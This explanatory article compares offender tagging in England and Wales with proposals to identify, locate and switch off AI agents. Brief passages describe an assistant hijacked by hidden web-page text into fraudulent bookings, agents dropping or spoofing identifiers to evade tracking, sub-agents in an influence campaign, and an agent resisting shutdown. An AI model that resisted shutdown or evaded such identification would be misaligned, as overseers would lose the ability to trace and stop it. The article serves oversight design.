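# What the electronic monitoring of offenders teaches about tracking requirements for AI agents

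## How offenders are tagged and what tracking AI agents would involve

Electronic monitoring, or tagging, is the use of a worn or carried device to check from a distance whether a person is obeying conditions set by a court, prison or immigration authority. The usual device is a tag strapped to the ankle, and the conditions may include staying at home overnight, keeping out of a particular area or not drinking. England and Wales introduced tagging in 1999. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Electronic monitoring caseload*, 27,496 people there were assigned equipment on 30 September 2026, roughly double the number at the start of 2021, though a change of definition makes the comparison inexact.

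Governments, standards bodies and researchers now propose to track AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks largely on their own. Under these proposals, an agent would have an identity that can be checked, and someone could find out where it is running and switch it off remotely. Electronic tagging of offenders has run long enough for auditors and criminologists to count its failures. The system in England and Wales is especially well documented because *Electronic monitoring* (2026), a report by the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, follows the process from the first order to the removal of the tag.

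### The devices

The oldest device is the radio-frequency tag, also known as a curfew tag. It keeps up a short-range radio link with a base unit in the home of the tagged person, called the wearer. The University of Leeds' *How does the technology work?* explains that if the tag goes out of range, the link breaks and the system generates an alert. An alert is an automatic message that the wearer may have broken a condition or that the device has a fault. A breach is an actual failure to obey a condition, and much of the work of monitoring is working out which alerts are breaches. The radio-frequency tag shows only whether the wearer is near the base unit, not where they went after leaving, but it needs no charging. It suits curfews, which typically run from 7pm to 7am according to HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Electronic monitoring*.

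A GPS tag finds the wearer's position by satellite and reports it over the mobile network. England and Wales began rolling out these tags nationally in November 2018. Because the tag records movements around the clock, it can monitor several conditions at once. The Ministry of Justice's *Technical note* (2026) to its tagging statistics lists curfews, exclusion zones, attendance at a required appointment and "trail monitoring", a constant record of the person's whereabouts. The wearer has to charge the tag for at least an hour every day. *Electronic tags*, the government's guide for wearers, warns that a flat battery may count as a breach, which could send them back to court or prison.

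Alcohol tags monitor drinking rather than location, by testing the wearer's sweat every 30 minutes. They send the readings once a day, at a set time when the wearer must be within 10 metres of the base station, so nobody may know about a drink at noon until the evening. A court can ban a person from drinking for up to 120 days as part of a community or suspended sentence, provided alcohol contributed to the offence. People leaving prison may face a total ban or a looser limit that their probation officer sets.

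Since November 2022, the Home Office, which runs immigration control, has also monitored some people on immigration bail with a device they carry rather than wear. The device checks their biometrics at intervals, and these repeated identity checks link it to the person, as the strap does on an ankle tag.

GPS tags are now the most common type. In March 2026, 57% of people with tags wore GPS devices, 31% wore curfew devices and 18% wore alcohol tags, according to official figures reproduced by the Prisoners' Advice Service. The shares add up to more than 100% because some people wear two tags.

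### Who wears a tag

"Offender tagging" is a loose name for the practice, because many of the people tagged are awaiting a hearing or trial and have not been convicted of the offence in question. In September 2026, the largest group was the 10,290 people who had left prison under supervision. Some of them were on home detention curfew, which releases prisoners early on condition that they spend set hours at home. Another 9,060 people were on court bail, 4,041 were on immigration bail and 4,003 were tagged as part of a court sentence. The remaining 102 were "specials", a category for terrorism cases, serious organised crime and others whom the authorities judge to pose a high risk of serious harm.

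Tagging is far more often a condition of living outside prison than a punishment in its own right. Only 3% of people serving court orders wore a tag in mid-2025, according to *Electronic Monitoring* (Gormley and Hamilton, 2025). *Electronic monitoring in practice*, published by the Criminal Justice Joint Inspectorates in October 2026, says the authorities increasingly rely on tagging as an alternative to custody because prisons are overcrowded. It adds that tagging is now also supposed to protect the public, keep victims safe, support rehabilitation and improve compliance.

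### From order to removal

Two private companies run the equipment under contracts with the Ministry of Justice. Allied Universal Electronic Monitoring, formerly G4S, supplies the tags and the monitoring system. Serco, an outsourcing company, fits and removes the tags and watches the signals. HM Prison and Probation Service, an agency of the ministry, oversees both companies. Public bodies decide who must wear a tag and what to do when something goes wrong.

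Suppose a court grants bail to a man awaiting trial, on condition that he stays at home from 7pm to 7am. The court sends an order to Serco, whose staff visit his home, fit him with a tag and install the base unit. If he is out or refuses, Serco has to try once more. Once the equipment is in place, its signals go to Serco's monitoring centre, which works day and night.

One evening he walks out at nine. The tag loses its link and the system raises an alert. Serco's staff review it, since a lost signal can have an innocent cause, and notify the police if they conclude that he may have broken his curfew. They then send a "breach pack" of documents and evidence to help officers decide what to do. The police might not act on it, but if they arrest him and bring him back to court, the court can release him on the same conditions, change the conditions or hold him in custody until trial. When the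 order ends, Serco visits again to collect the equipment.

For other wearers, the middle of this chain stays the same, but different bodies initiate the tagging and respond to breaches. When someone leaves prison, the condition is set by the prison or the Parole Board, which decides on the release of some prisoners, and the probation service responds to a breach. Its options range from a conversation about compliance or a formal warning to recall to prison. Probation also responds to breaches by people serving a court sentence, but the last resort for them is a return to court. In immigration cases, the Home Office requests the tag and responds to breaches, with measures ranging from adjusted bail conditions to detention for removal from the country. A mixture of probation, police and the Home Office handles the specials, and Serco's contract requires a quicker reaction in these cases.

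The tag supplies information but does not stop anyone. Every consequence depends on somebody in another organisation reading that information and deciding to act. The police and the courts are independent of the agency that oversees Serco and Allied, and the National Audit Office found that no one owned the system as a whole.

### AI agents and the proposals to track them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, with little human direction. For example, an agent told to arrange a trip might search timetables, compare prices, fill in forms and pay, whereas a chatbot might only answer a question about train times. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines general-purpose agents more formally as systems that "autonomously plan and act to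 accomplish complex goals". It names four capabilities: perception, planning, memory and execution. Execution raises concern because agents act directly on other systems, and people have fewer chances to step in before a mistake has consequences.

Each AI agent has, or should have, an operator, meaning the person or organisation that runs it and can be held accountable for it. Electronic tagging has no equivalent role, because offenders who wear tags are responsible for themselves.

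Identification is the most developed proposal. An agent identifier is a checkable label that shows which agent is acting and who is responsible for it. It lets others verify what they are dealing with and helps investigators trace an action to its source. Bengio and colleagues report that the Cyberspace Administration of China has called for a central registration platform for looking up an agent's developer and declared capabilities.

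Location tracking concerns hardware. Location verification tests where a computer chip physically is, and so where the AI running on it is. Such a test would be useful to a government that restricts exports of advanced chips. But it would locate only the machine, and software can move from one machine to another.

Remote disabling means stopping an agent from a distance by ending its process, withdrawing the credentials that let it into other systems, or switching off its hardware. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government regulator, also recommends running kill switches on separate infrastructure, where the agent cannot tamper with them.

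Much of this is still guidance. Bengio and colleagues call the governance of agents a nascent field, with less agreement among developers and among countries than in older areas of AI risk. But parts of it already exist in products. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for instance, cryptographically signs its web requests so that sites can tell it from an impostor.

### Matching the tagging chain to its AI counterpart

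Comparing these proposals with ankle tags is an inference, because the research on tagging covers only people. The College of Policing's *Electronic monitoring of offenders* summarises two systematic reviews, one of 33 studies and one of 11, whose subjects were offenders and suspects, mostly in North America and Europe. The measured effects of tagging on their behaviour cannot simply be assumed to apply to software. The organisational lessons apply more readily, since any tracking regime needs someone to attach the label, someone to notice trouble and someone to respond.

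The table below pairs each part of the offender tagging system with its nearest equivalent for AI agents. The AI column draws mainly on practices that Bengio and colleagues collect, and some of them are still only recommendations.

| Link | Tagging in England and Wales | Nearest counterpart for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Order | A court, prison, the Parole Board or the Home Office imposes a condition on a person | A law, standard or platform rule requires agents of a certain kind to be identifiable |
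| Fitting | Serco attaches a tag that Allied supplies | A developer or cloud platform issues an identifier and credentials; the operator registers the agent |
| Monitoring | The tag reports presence, position or alcohol level to Serco's centre | Logs record the agent's actions; location verification checks the chip |
| Alert | The system flags a possible breach; Serco reviews it and notifies officials | Software flags unusual behaviour to the operator |
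| Response | Police, probation or the Home Office warn, return to court, recall or detain | The operator or platform slows, pauses, isolates or shuts down the agent |
| Removal | Serco takes off the tag when the order ends | The operator revokes the credentials, ends any sub-agents and keeps the records |

Some rows fit AI agents better than others. An agent has no body to strap a tag to, so the fitting row more closely resembles the Home Office's carried device, which relies on fresh identity checks instead of a strap. Monitoring covers more ground for AI than for people. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in *International AI Safety Report* that it can apply to hardware, to the prompts a model receives, to its internal computations and to its outputs. A log of an agent's actions is arguably closer to an alcohol tag than to a GPS tag, because it records the conduct that the rule is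 about, whereas conduct has to be inferred from the positions a GPS tag records.

The response row is the weakest match. When a wearer breaks a curfew, a public body with legal powers decides what happens next. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, leaves deployers (the organisations that put an agent to use) to set the thresholds for intervention, and makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for undoing its effects. An alert about a misbehaving agent may therefore go first to the company that profits from it. Unlike a probation officer, that company can directly halt the party being tracked. On removal, the paper leaves the safe retirement of agents to future work.

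Three further differences between wearers and agents bear on how much of the tagging evidence applies:

- A person has one body, while an agent can be copied. A tag on one ankle accounts for the whole of its wearer. An identifier on one running program does not account for a second copy started elsewhere, and copying is routine: Bengio and colleagues describe systems that create, clone and destroy short-lived agents so quickly that lasting credentials become unworkable.

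- A tag normally follows a decision about an individual, while rules for agents would cover a whole class. The contrast is one of degree. The *Technical note* describes a pilot across 19 police forces in which GPS tagging is mandatory for eligible adults who leave prison after a sentence of 90 days or more for theft, burglary or robbery. The Immigration Act 2016 likewise put a duty on the Home Secretary to tag foreign offenders who face deportation. These schemes are closer to what lawmakers have in mind for agents than a bail decision is.

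- A person can fear punishment, and whether an agent can is uncertain. One way that tagging might reduce crime is by raising the wearer's risk of being caught, according to the College of Policing, although the underlying studies held too little information to test this. Being caught matters to a wearer because prison may follow. An agent might resist being shut down because shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task, but that would not show that the threat of shutdown makes it behave better beforehand. Its operator, on the other hand, is a person or a company, and can be fined.

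## Attaching a tag to a person and an identifier to an agent

A tag produces no data until someone has written a correct order, found the person named in it and fitted the device. In England and Wales these steps go wrong so often that several thousand people who should be wearing a working tag are not. Enrolling AI agents would not require home visits, but whoever kept the register could still make many of the same mistakes.

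### Errors in the order

Serco, the company that fits the tags, receives about 1,300 tasks a day from courts, prisons and other public bodies, and about 220 of these are new tagging orders. Court staff told the National Audit Office that mistakes are common because they type the orders by hand, often during a live hearing. Some orders lack personal details or paperwork, and others give the wrong address. HM Prison and Probation Service, the agency that oversees the contract, estimates that one order in four contains an error.

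The agency's remedy is a partly automated ordering system that checks the data. In May 2026 about 21% of orders in the new system still had errors, although the rollout was not due to finish until December. The checks can catch an empty address field, but not an address that the person left last week. A review for the Ministry of Justice found that Serco often has to correct errors made by the prison service and the courts, because accountability for creating orders is weak.

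### Visits that end without a tag

In 2025 Serco tagged 45% of adults within the standard two attempts. Between January and April 2026 it tagged 62%, though the National Audit Office warns against a direct comparison because the periods differ in length. Some people were out when Serco called, some refused the tag, and some orders reached Serco late.

Yet Serco met its 95% target for tag-fitting in February 2026, when it fitted tags to 62% of the people it visited. It meets the target if, in 95% of adult cases, it makes the required attempts to fit a tag by midnight on the day after the order arrives. Suppose it receives 100 orders on a Monday. If its staff make the required attempts at 95 of the addresses by the end of Tuesday, it meets the target, even if a third of the people never come to the door.

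There is a case for setting a contract target for visits, because Serco controls whether it turns up on time but cannot make anyone stay in for an appointment. But a punctual visit to an empty house leaves the person untagged, and for a long time the prison and probation service did not routinely track how many visits succeeded. It began reporting that figure in May 2026, two years after Serco took over. Officials also could not always rely on Serco to notify them of individual failed fittings. In November 2025 Serco met its standard for these notifications in only 68% of cases, although the figure rose to 96% the next month.

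A registry of AI agents could make the same mistake by reporting how many operators had signed up or how many identifiers it had issued. Both numbers could rise while most working agents carried no valid identifier. The tagging service can at least compare the tags it has fitted with the orders it has received. A registry would have no such total, because no court issues an order for each new agent. It would need to estimate one, perhaps by sampling the agents that turn up at banks or online shops and counting how many present a valid identifier.

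Late fitting is a separate problem. EconoTimes' *U.K. Inspectors Find Electronic Tags Were Often Installed Late* (2026) reports on the 180 cases that the Criminal Justice Joint Inspectorates examined for their October 2026 inspection. Inspectors judged that Serco had fitted 55% of GPS and radio-frequency tags promptly. About one person in five waited more than two weeks. In nearly one case in ten, nobody had assigned equipment even five months after monitoring should have begun.

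People waiting for a tag may have to stay at home for long periods, and victims wait as well. A woman named Michelle told the *Guardian* that her former partner, who she said had threatened her with a knife, left prison on 15 October without the GPS tag that a police liaison officer had promised. He still had no tag when the newspaper published her account.

A faster visit would not help people who leave prison with nowhere to live. Nacro's *Enhancing the rehabilitative impact of electronic monitoring* (2025) calls tagging "unviable" for them. The Ministry of Justice has accepted part of this point, and its new presumption that prison leavers will wear a tag has an exception for cases where tagging is unsuitable, for example because of homelessness.

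Fitting the tag before the person leaves prison is one way to avoid missed appointments. Inspectors found a pilot of this still running at six prisons, although it had formally ended. The same approach would be far easier with AI agents, because a company that runs them for its customers could give each agent an identifier before it first acts. The 45% fitting rate is therefore a poor guide to how often agents would go without an identifier. The 21% error rate is more relevant, because an automated system can still assign the wrong one.

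Registering agents may also bring sudden surges of work, as tagging offenders has. In October 2024, soon after the government began releasing some prisoners early, 7,000 visits to fit, check or remove tags were more than three days overdue. Serco had inherited a backlog of 1,200, and it admitted making matters worse by introducing a new IT system before it fully understood how the work was done. The backlog fell below 400 in November. A law that required every existing agent to register by a single date could produce a similar rush, at least where a person had to check the applications.

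### How many people are unmonitored

An unmonitored case is a person under an active tagging order who has no working tag. In March 2026 the prison and probation service was reviewing about 8,900 cases in which its records showed an active order but no tag. These cases made up 24% of the people who should have had a tag.

The true number of unmonitored people could have been lower, because some of the 8,900 orders had already ended and staff had left them open by mistake. It could also have been higher, since the review left out people whose devices had been disconnected for 14 days or more, for instance because they had stopped charging them. The official statistics still counted these people as tagged.

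On 10 July 2026, the day the National Audit Office published its findings, the ministry produced its own figure, which *Watchdog sounds alarm on MoJ's tagging ambitions* (Dunton, 2026) gives as approximately 5,450. That would be about 15% of the roughly 37,000 people who were supposed to be wearing tags in March, which is the highest share the prison and probation service has said it can tolerate. The share will be larger once officials remove expired orders from the 37,000.

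Officials had begun removing them in June. *Electronic tagging numbers drop after data clean-up reveals expired monitoring orders* (Solicitor News, 2026) reports that they closed expired orders that were still active on the supplier's database, along with expired cases whose equipment had not communicated for more than 14 days. The number of people with assigned equipment fell from 28,687 at the end of March to 27,847 at the end of June. The ministry attributed the fall to the clean-up, not to tagging being used less.

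Such a clean-up does not last long. Between April and June 2026 the authorities started 19,512 new orders, equivalent to about 70% of the number of people on record, and completed 22,322. Records go out of date at that pace even without typing errors. A register of AI agents would change much faster, since an agent may finish its work within minutes.

Nobody knows how much harm the gaps have done. The National Audit Office found that the prison and probation service could not reliably say how long people went unmonitored or whether they reoffended in the meantime. The service checks for tagging failures when it reviews serious further offences, and said it had found no increase in offences linked to them. That is mildly reassuring, but these reviews leave out less serious crimes.

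Even a person with a working tag may be only partly monitored. In a desk aid, HM Inspectorate of Probation tells probation staff to check that the wearer has the correct equipment and that it covers every condition that should be monitored. A man with a curfew and a drinking ban might wear a curfew tag but nothing to measure alcohol, and a simple count of tagged people would still treat him as a success.

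### Cutting the strap

A wearer can also cut the tag off. Sensors in the tag detect this and send a tamper alert, but someone then has to find the wearer and fit another tag, or persuade the police or the probation service to act.

During its difficult first year, Serco was slow to do this sort of work. Its score for reinstalling equipment fell from 58% in August 2024 to zero in December, then rose to 15% in January 2025, after which Serco no longer had to report it. Between August 2024 and July 2025, its score for visits to remove equipment in tampering cases fell from 63% to 20%. The score for other removals fell less, from 86% to 68%. The measures used since November 2025 do not separate out tampering cases, so it is unclear whether Serco's later improvement on removals extends to them.

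Figures on how often people tamper are also hard to interpret. According to Solicitor News, alcohol tags registered neither tampering nor drinking on 98.3% of the days people wore them in June 2026. About 5,100 people were wearing alcohol tags, so the other 1.7% means alerts for nearly 90 people a day. However, the statistic combines drinking with tampering and covers only days when the tag was on, so someone who cuts off a tag and disappears would drop out of it.

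Tamper detection works because the monitoring centre knows whose signal to expect. If a wearer's tag goes silent, the centre can look up the wearer's name, address and order. A website has no list of AI agents to expect. If an agent discards its identifier, the site cannot tell from the missing identifier alone whether the visitor is an agent or a person. The company running the agent could notice that the identifier was missing, but only if it was watching and wanted to know.

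### What an agent identifier labels

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) set out an early design for labelling AI systems. At the time, commercial assistants could search the web and send emails but struggled with complex tasks. Agents have advanced a great deal since, but anyone designing an identifier still has to decide what it should refer to.

An identifier could be attached to a model, a system or an instance. A model is the trained network itself, such as GPT-4. A system is the product built around it, such as ChatGPT, which may use several models. An instance is one run of the system, roughly a single chat session. The operator is the person or organization that runs them.

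Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to book a hotel, and hidden text on a web page hijacks the assistant, which then sends the hotel a string of fraudulent bookings. A label for the model would also cover a vast number of harmless sessions. A label for the operator would give the hotel someone to complain to, but would not show which session made the bookings. Chan and colleagues therefore attach the label to the instance, which they define by its initial user and its context window, the text that the model is working from. If the user regenerates an answer, that creates a new instance.

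Their label combines a unique string of characters with a set of attributes. The string works like an aircraft's tail number, which lets an inspector look up the maintenance record of one particular Boeing 747. The attributes, which correspond to that record, might include safety test results, previous incidents, the agent's current instructions, and any other agents it has started. Some would describe only that instance, while others would apply to a whole version of the system. The attributes could also name the deployer, by which they mean a company that runs AI systems for users. They would attach the user's identity only where the stakes are high, such as when an AI system interacts with critical infrastructure, partly because of the risk to privacy.

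Existing labels do not reliably identify individual agents. Many online services issue tokens, which are credentials that a program presents when it connects. A token usually identifies a user or a device, and it cannot be used to follow an agent from one service to another. A user account distinguishes between customers, but not between two agents working for the same customer. A program can also state the name of the AI system behind it, but an impostor can state the same name.

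An instance is harder to define for an agent than for a chatbot. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their basic definition ignores memory. An agent that remembers last month's work may start a new session today with the same habits and false information. A bank or a hotel would want to know about its earlier incidents, but a label that began with today's session would show none of them unless somebody had linked the sessions.

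### Issuing, checking and withdrawing an identifier

In the simplest arrangement, the deployer creates the label when the session begins. The agent then contacts a website, and the label travels with its request as a piece of structured data. Before relying on it, the website needs to establish four things:

1. Nobody altered the label on the way.
2. The label really came from the deployer it names.
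3. It belongs to this agent, and not to another that has borrowed it.
4. The deployer deserves to be trusted.

Existing technology can help with most of this. The encryption that protects ordinary web traffic guards against changes in transit. The deployer can prove where a label came from by signing it with a private key. The website checks the signature against the matching public key, and a trusted third party can confirm who owns that key. For the third problem, Chan and colleagues point to C2PA, a standard for attaching information about origin to content, which could tie the label to what the agent sends.

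OpenAI's ChatGPT agent does part of this by signing its web requests. The signatures do not show whether someone has hijacked the session, because a hijacked agent would send its requests through the same channel.

Cryptography cannot show whether the deployer deserves trust or filled in the label correctly. A digital signature could prove that a tagging order came from the court, but if the order had the wrong address, Serco would still go to the wrong house. Similarly, a label that named the wrong operator or listed an outdated safety test would pass every technical check. A mistake in a deployer's template would appear on every agent created from it. Experience with tagging orders suggests that automated checks on the form would catch only some of these errors. Penalizing deployers for mistakes in their labels might help more, which is roughly what the tagging system fails to do with courts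 and prisons.

Chan and colleagues mention a further complication but leave it for later work. One company may run a system on behalf of a second company, which modifies it and offers it to the public. The first company knows most about the model, and the second knows what it has changed and who the customers are. Neither could write an accurate label alone, so a scheme would need to settle which company signs the label and which is responsible for its contents.

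A label also has to end. The deployer can give it an expiry date or publish a notice that it is no longer valid. A notice works only if websites check for it, because a site that checks only the signature will keep accepting a cancelled label. Withdrawing an agent's credentials can also stop the agent, but its label has to end even if it finishes its job without incident.

Tagging has also had problems at this stage. Only about 60% of equipment comes back after an order ends, and the June clean-up found orders that had expired without anyone closing them. Those lapses cost money and distort the statistics. The danger would be greater with an AI agent, because another program could use a credential that was still valid to act in the agent's name.

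The records should outlast the label, since an investigator may not learn of an incident until long after the agent has stopped. Chan and colleagues suggest that the right retention period will depend on the field, and note that financial institutions already have to keep certain records for a set time.

### Operators who stay outside, copies and sub-agents

Labelling agents depends on deployers being willing to issue the labels. Chan and colleagues distinguish centralised deployment, in which a company runs the AI for its users, from decentralised deployment, in which users run it themselves on their own or rented machines. In the decentralised case, a user who wants to stay anonymous can leave the label off.

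It would therefore be easiest to enrol careful, law-abiding operators and hardest to enrol those that worry regulators most. Tagging has a similar problem, since some people refuse the device or are never at home. But the order names them, so the police can look for them, whereas a regulator may not even know that an unlabelled agent exists.

A copy of an agent may carry no label at all. If someone copies the agent's label and keys too, two programs can present the same identity. A website's operator might become suspicious if both appeared there at once, but the operators of two different websites would have no reason to compare their records. Chan and colleagues call the use of a genuine label on someone else's agent "instance spoofing". They propose binding each label to a particular instance, which works only as long as the keys stay secret.

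Sub-agents, the helpers an agent starts to handle parts of a task, are easier to deal with, at least when everyone cooperates. Chan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an AI system to run a personalised influence campaign. The system creates many sub-agents, each of which tries to influence a different person. If every sub-agent's label points back to the original system, an investigator who catches one can trace the rest of the campaign to its source. Without those links, the investigator would have many seemingly unrelated messages.

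The links need to survive each handover. A deployer can record the sub-agents it runs, but if an agent starts a helper on another company's service, that company has to accept the link and pass it on. If any service fails to do so, the link is lost. Lasting credentials also do not suit the very short-lived agents that the Singapore Consensus describes. It may make more sense to give the operator a lasting identity and issue each agent a temporary credential that identifies the operator. An investigator would then have someone to contact even if the agent no longer exists.

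### Whether websites could refuse unlabelled agents

Supporters of identifiers reply that websites and payment firms could press uncooperative operators to label their agents even if the law did not, because an agent is of little use if it cannot reach other people's services. Chan and colleagues suggest milder forms of pressure. A service that handles financial transactions could limit how many requests an unlabelled agent makes, and a website could let labelled agents skip CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep automated programs out.

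The paper cites HTTPS, the secure form of web connection, as a precedent. No central authority enforced it, but it gradually became the norm as awareness of its benefits spread and browsers and search engines promoted it. This is reasonable evidence that a voluntary standard can spread when a few powerful intermediaries want it to.

A browser can always tell whether a website has a valid certificate, but a website that receives an unlabelled visitor has to work out whether the visitor is an agent or a human. If it turns away everyone without a label, it loses its human customers too. It could use CAPTCHAs to separate them, but Chan and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that advances in AI may defeat these puzzles.

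Chan and colleagues called for limited experiments and said that agents without labels should still be able to use services. A site can verify ChatGPT agent's signatures and give known agents better treatment while still admitting everybody else. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act provides for telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, but not which one it is or who runs it. The registration platform proposed in China would help identify only agents whose developers had registered.

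Payment firms are in a stronger position than most websites because a payment has to come from an account, and the bank has usually identified the account holder. The bank could require customers to declare any agent that spends their money, and hold them responsible for any they don't declare, without having to guess whether each visitor is human. This would not cover agents that only read pages or post messages, since they don't need to use a bank.

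## Finding the location of a person, a chip and an agent

Most tagging conditions are about places. A judge may want to know whether a man is at home at midnight, or whether he has gone near his former partner's house, and a GPS tag records where he is. Some US lawmakers want similar information about the advanced chips that run AI, to stop smugglers from taking them to China. But a chip's location reveals much less about an AI agent than a tag's location reveals about its wearer.

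### How a GPS tag reports a position

A GPS tag calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites, and officials can view the wearer's movements on a map.

*Report on the Results of the CDCR Two-Piece GPS System Field Test* (Jannetta, Myers and colleagues, 2007) describes several ways the location record can fail. Buildings block satellite signals, so a tag often cannot find its position indoors. The arrangement of the satellites can also cause "drift", in which the recorded position moves away from the wearer's real one, usually for a few minutes. A flat battery stops the recording. Losing the mobile signal is less serious, because the tag keeps storing positions and sends them when it reconnects, but until then officials may not know where the wearer is.

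An official sets rules about the wearer's location by drawing zones on a map. An inclusion zone surrounds a place where the wearer must be at certain times, such as his home during a curfew, and an exclusion zone surrounds a place he must avoid, such as a past victim's home. If the recorded position is on the wrong side of a boundary, the system raises an alert. Drift can therefore make a man asleep in bed appear to have left his house. In *Examining GPS Monitoring Alerts Triggered By Sex Offenders*, Armstrong and Freeman (2011) found that such equipment problems took up a lot of probation staff's time in Arizona.

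Zones also go out of date. On three occasions in California, a parole officer left a zone around a wearer's old address for several days after the wearer moved. The system then raised alerts that lasted his whole curfew, although the tag was reporting his position correctly.

A radio-frequency tag does not drift, because it never calculates a position, and it works well indoors, where GPS is weakest. California tried one device that used both methods. While its tracker was in the charger, the device stopped taking GPS readings and checked only whether the wearer was within about 250 feet.

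### California's field test

In August 2007, California's parole service began a 60-day test of two GPS tag designs on people it classed as high-risk sex offenders. A one-piece unit puts all the equipment on the ankle. With a two-piece unit, the wearer has a small radio cuff on the ankle and carries the GPS tracker separately. If the cuff and tracker get too far apart, the system raises a "cuff leave" alert.

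The service planned to try 80 two-piece units from four suppliers but dropped two suppliers within two weeks. One had not met its contract terms, and wearers could take off the other's cuff without setting off an alarm. That left two parole officers, each supervising 20 people with two-piece units. Jannetta and colleagues compared these officers with two others in the same counties, whose 40 parolees kept their one-piece units. The researchers analysed the suppliers' data and the officers' time logs, interviewed staff and held focus groups with 12 wearers.

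| Measure | One-piece | Two-piece |
|---|---|---|
| Time without a satellite position, per wearer per day | 58 minutes | 58 minutes |
| Time out of contact with the monitoring centre, per wearer per day | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Alerts per day for 20 wearers | 6.8 | 8.5 |
| Alerts urgent enough for a call or text, per day for 20 wearers | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| Officer's time spent resolving alerts, per day for 20 wearers | 13.3 minutes | 15.6 minutes |
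| Wearers whose equipment needed replacing within 60 days | 0% | 35% |

With either design, the system could not locate the average wearer for about 4% of the day, but the gaps differed in length and frequency. The two-piece units lost their position often, for an average of 68 minutes at a time, while the one-piece units lost it rarely but for an average of more than ten hours, partly because a fault at the supplier left two units without a position for about a week. Under a target for average daily coverage, a wearer whom the system loses for an hour each day in a shopping centre would count much the same as one it cannot locate for a day and a half each month.

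Most wearers in the focus groups preferred the two-piece unit because it was easier to charge. People with one-piece units had to stay plugged into the wall and almost still for an hour twice a day, whereas the separate tracker could charge while the wearer slept. Most staff preferred the one-piece unit because nobody could leave it at home.

Some wearers went to work without their trackers, and officers could not always tell whether they had forgotten them or were trying to escape supervision. One man said he had a condition that impaired his memory. Another had his parole revoked after ten cuff-leave alerts in 30 days.

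The suppliers' settings affected the results too. One supplier's system allowed five minutes of separation before raising a cuff-leave alert and produced 1.7 of these alerts a day for 20 wearers. The other supplier's system allowed none and produced 5.9 a day, although some of those were raised because trackers lost their link with the cuffs.

The test was too small to settle which design was better, and Jannetta and colleagues did not recommend one over the other. Differences between four officers could explain much of the result, and California had already spent two years fixing problems with its one-piece units. Their evidence does show that a two-piece system locates the tracker, and that officials can infer the wearer's position only while the wearer and tracker stay together. Locating an AI agent through a chip is a harder version of this problem.

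### How a server can check where a chip is

GPS is a poor way to track AI chips. They sit in data centres, where metal and radio interference can block satellite signals, and an owner who wants to hide a chip can fake the signals. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), instead favours estimating a chip's location from how long it takes to answer a message.

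A trusted "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a challenge over the internet and starts timing. The chip uses a secret key to produce its reply, which proves that the reply came from that particular chip. When the reply arrives, the server can calculate the greatest possible distance to the chip:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling in both directions. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, or 0.01 seconds, they can cover 2,000 km, so the chip must be within 1,000 km of the server. It may be much closer, since internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route and equipment along the way adds delay.

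A chip can delay its reply but cannot make the signal travel faster, so a fast reply shows that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply does not show where it is. IAPS gives average round-trip times of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai and 349 milliseconds between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away. A reply that took 356 milliseconds could have come from anywhere on Earth, because the signal could have travelled up to 35,600 km each way and no two places are much more than 20,000 km apart.

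Some signals, such as radio, travel faster than signals in fibre. A regulator could allow for this by using the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second. The same 10-millisecond reply would then place the chip within 1,500 km. This is safer, but honest owners would find it harder to show that their chips were outside a restricted area. IAPS tried the stricter calculation on real internet timings and suggested that it might fail to clear legitimate chips more than half the time.

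A regulator can narrow down a chip's location if the chip replies to several servers. In the method described in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development (2025)*, each estimated distance gives a circle around a server, and the chip should be where the circles overlap. Export officials may need only one circle, as long as no part of it falls inside a prohibited country.

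That becomes difficult near borders. Seoul is about 600 km from Qingdao in China, so a server in Seoul would need a reply within 6 milliseconds to rule out Qingdao. According to *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016), which describes a similar check for websites, delays at the edge of the network are about 5 milliseconds. If the chip's round trip included that delay, only 1 millisecond would remain for travel, and the chip would have to be within about 100 km of the server to pass. Regulators would therefore need many more servers in East Asia than in South America.

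An owner with ample resources could distort the measurements by interfering with the network or the servers, so IAPS expects the method to deter and catch some smugglers but not all.

### What location checks would miss

The timing test works only once a chip is installed in a data centre and connected to a network. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that the test would not detect smuggling during shipping or storage. For chips in transit, the US has already used something more like an ankle tag. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in shipments they thought smugglers might divert.

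A missed timing test also leaves a permanent gap. A GPS tag can send its stored positions when it regains a mobile signal, but a later timing test cannot show where a chip was while it was offline. If a chip never replies, the regulator will notice only if it was expecting a reply. IAPS therefore suggests combining the tests with a central register of chips and their owners.

Inspectors could visit data centres instead, but owners can deceive them too. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men connected with the server company Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men sent servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Checking a machine's label is a weak test of its identity, just as checking that an ankle tag is being worn proves little unless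 someone also checks who is wearing it.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared inspections, videos, inventory systems and several electronic methods for locating AI chips. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that only physical inspections and timing tests were accurate, secure, verifiable and repeatable enough (*Should We Track AI Chips?*, 2026). In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, timing tests always found at least as many smuggled chips per dollar as inspections did. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run.

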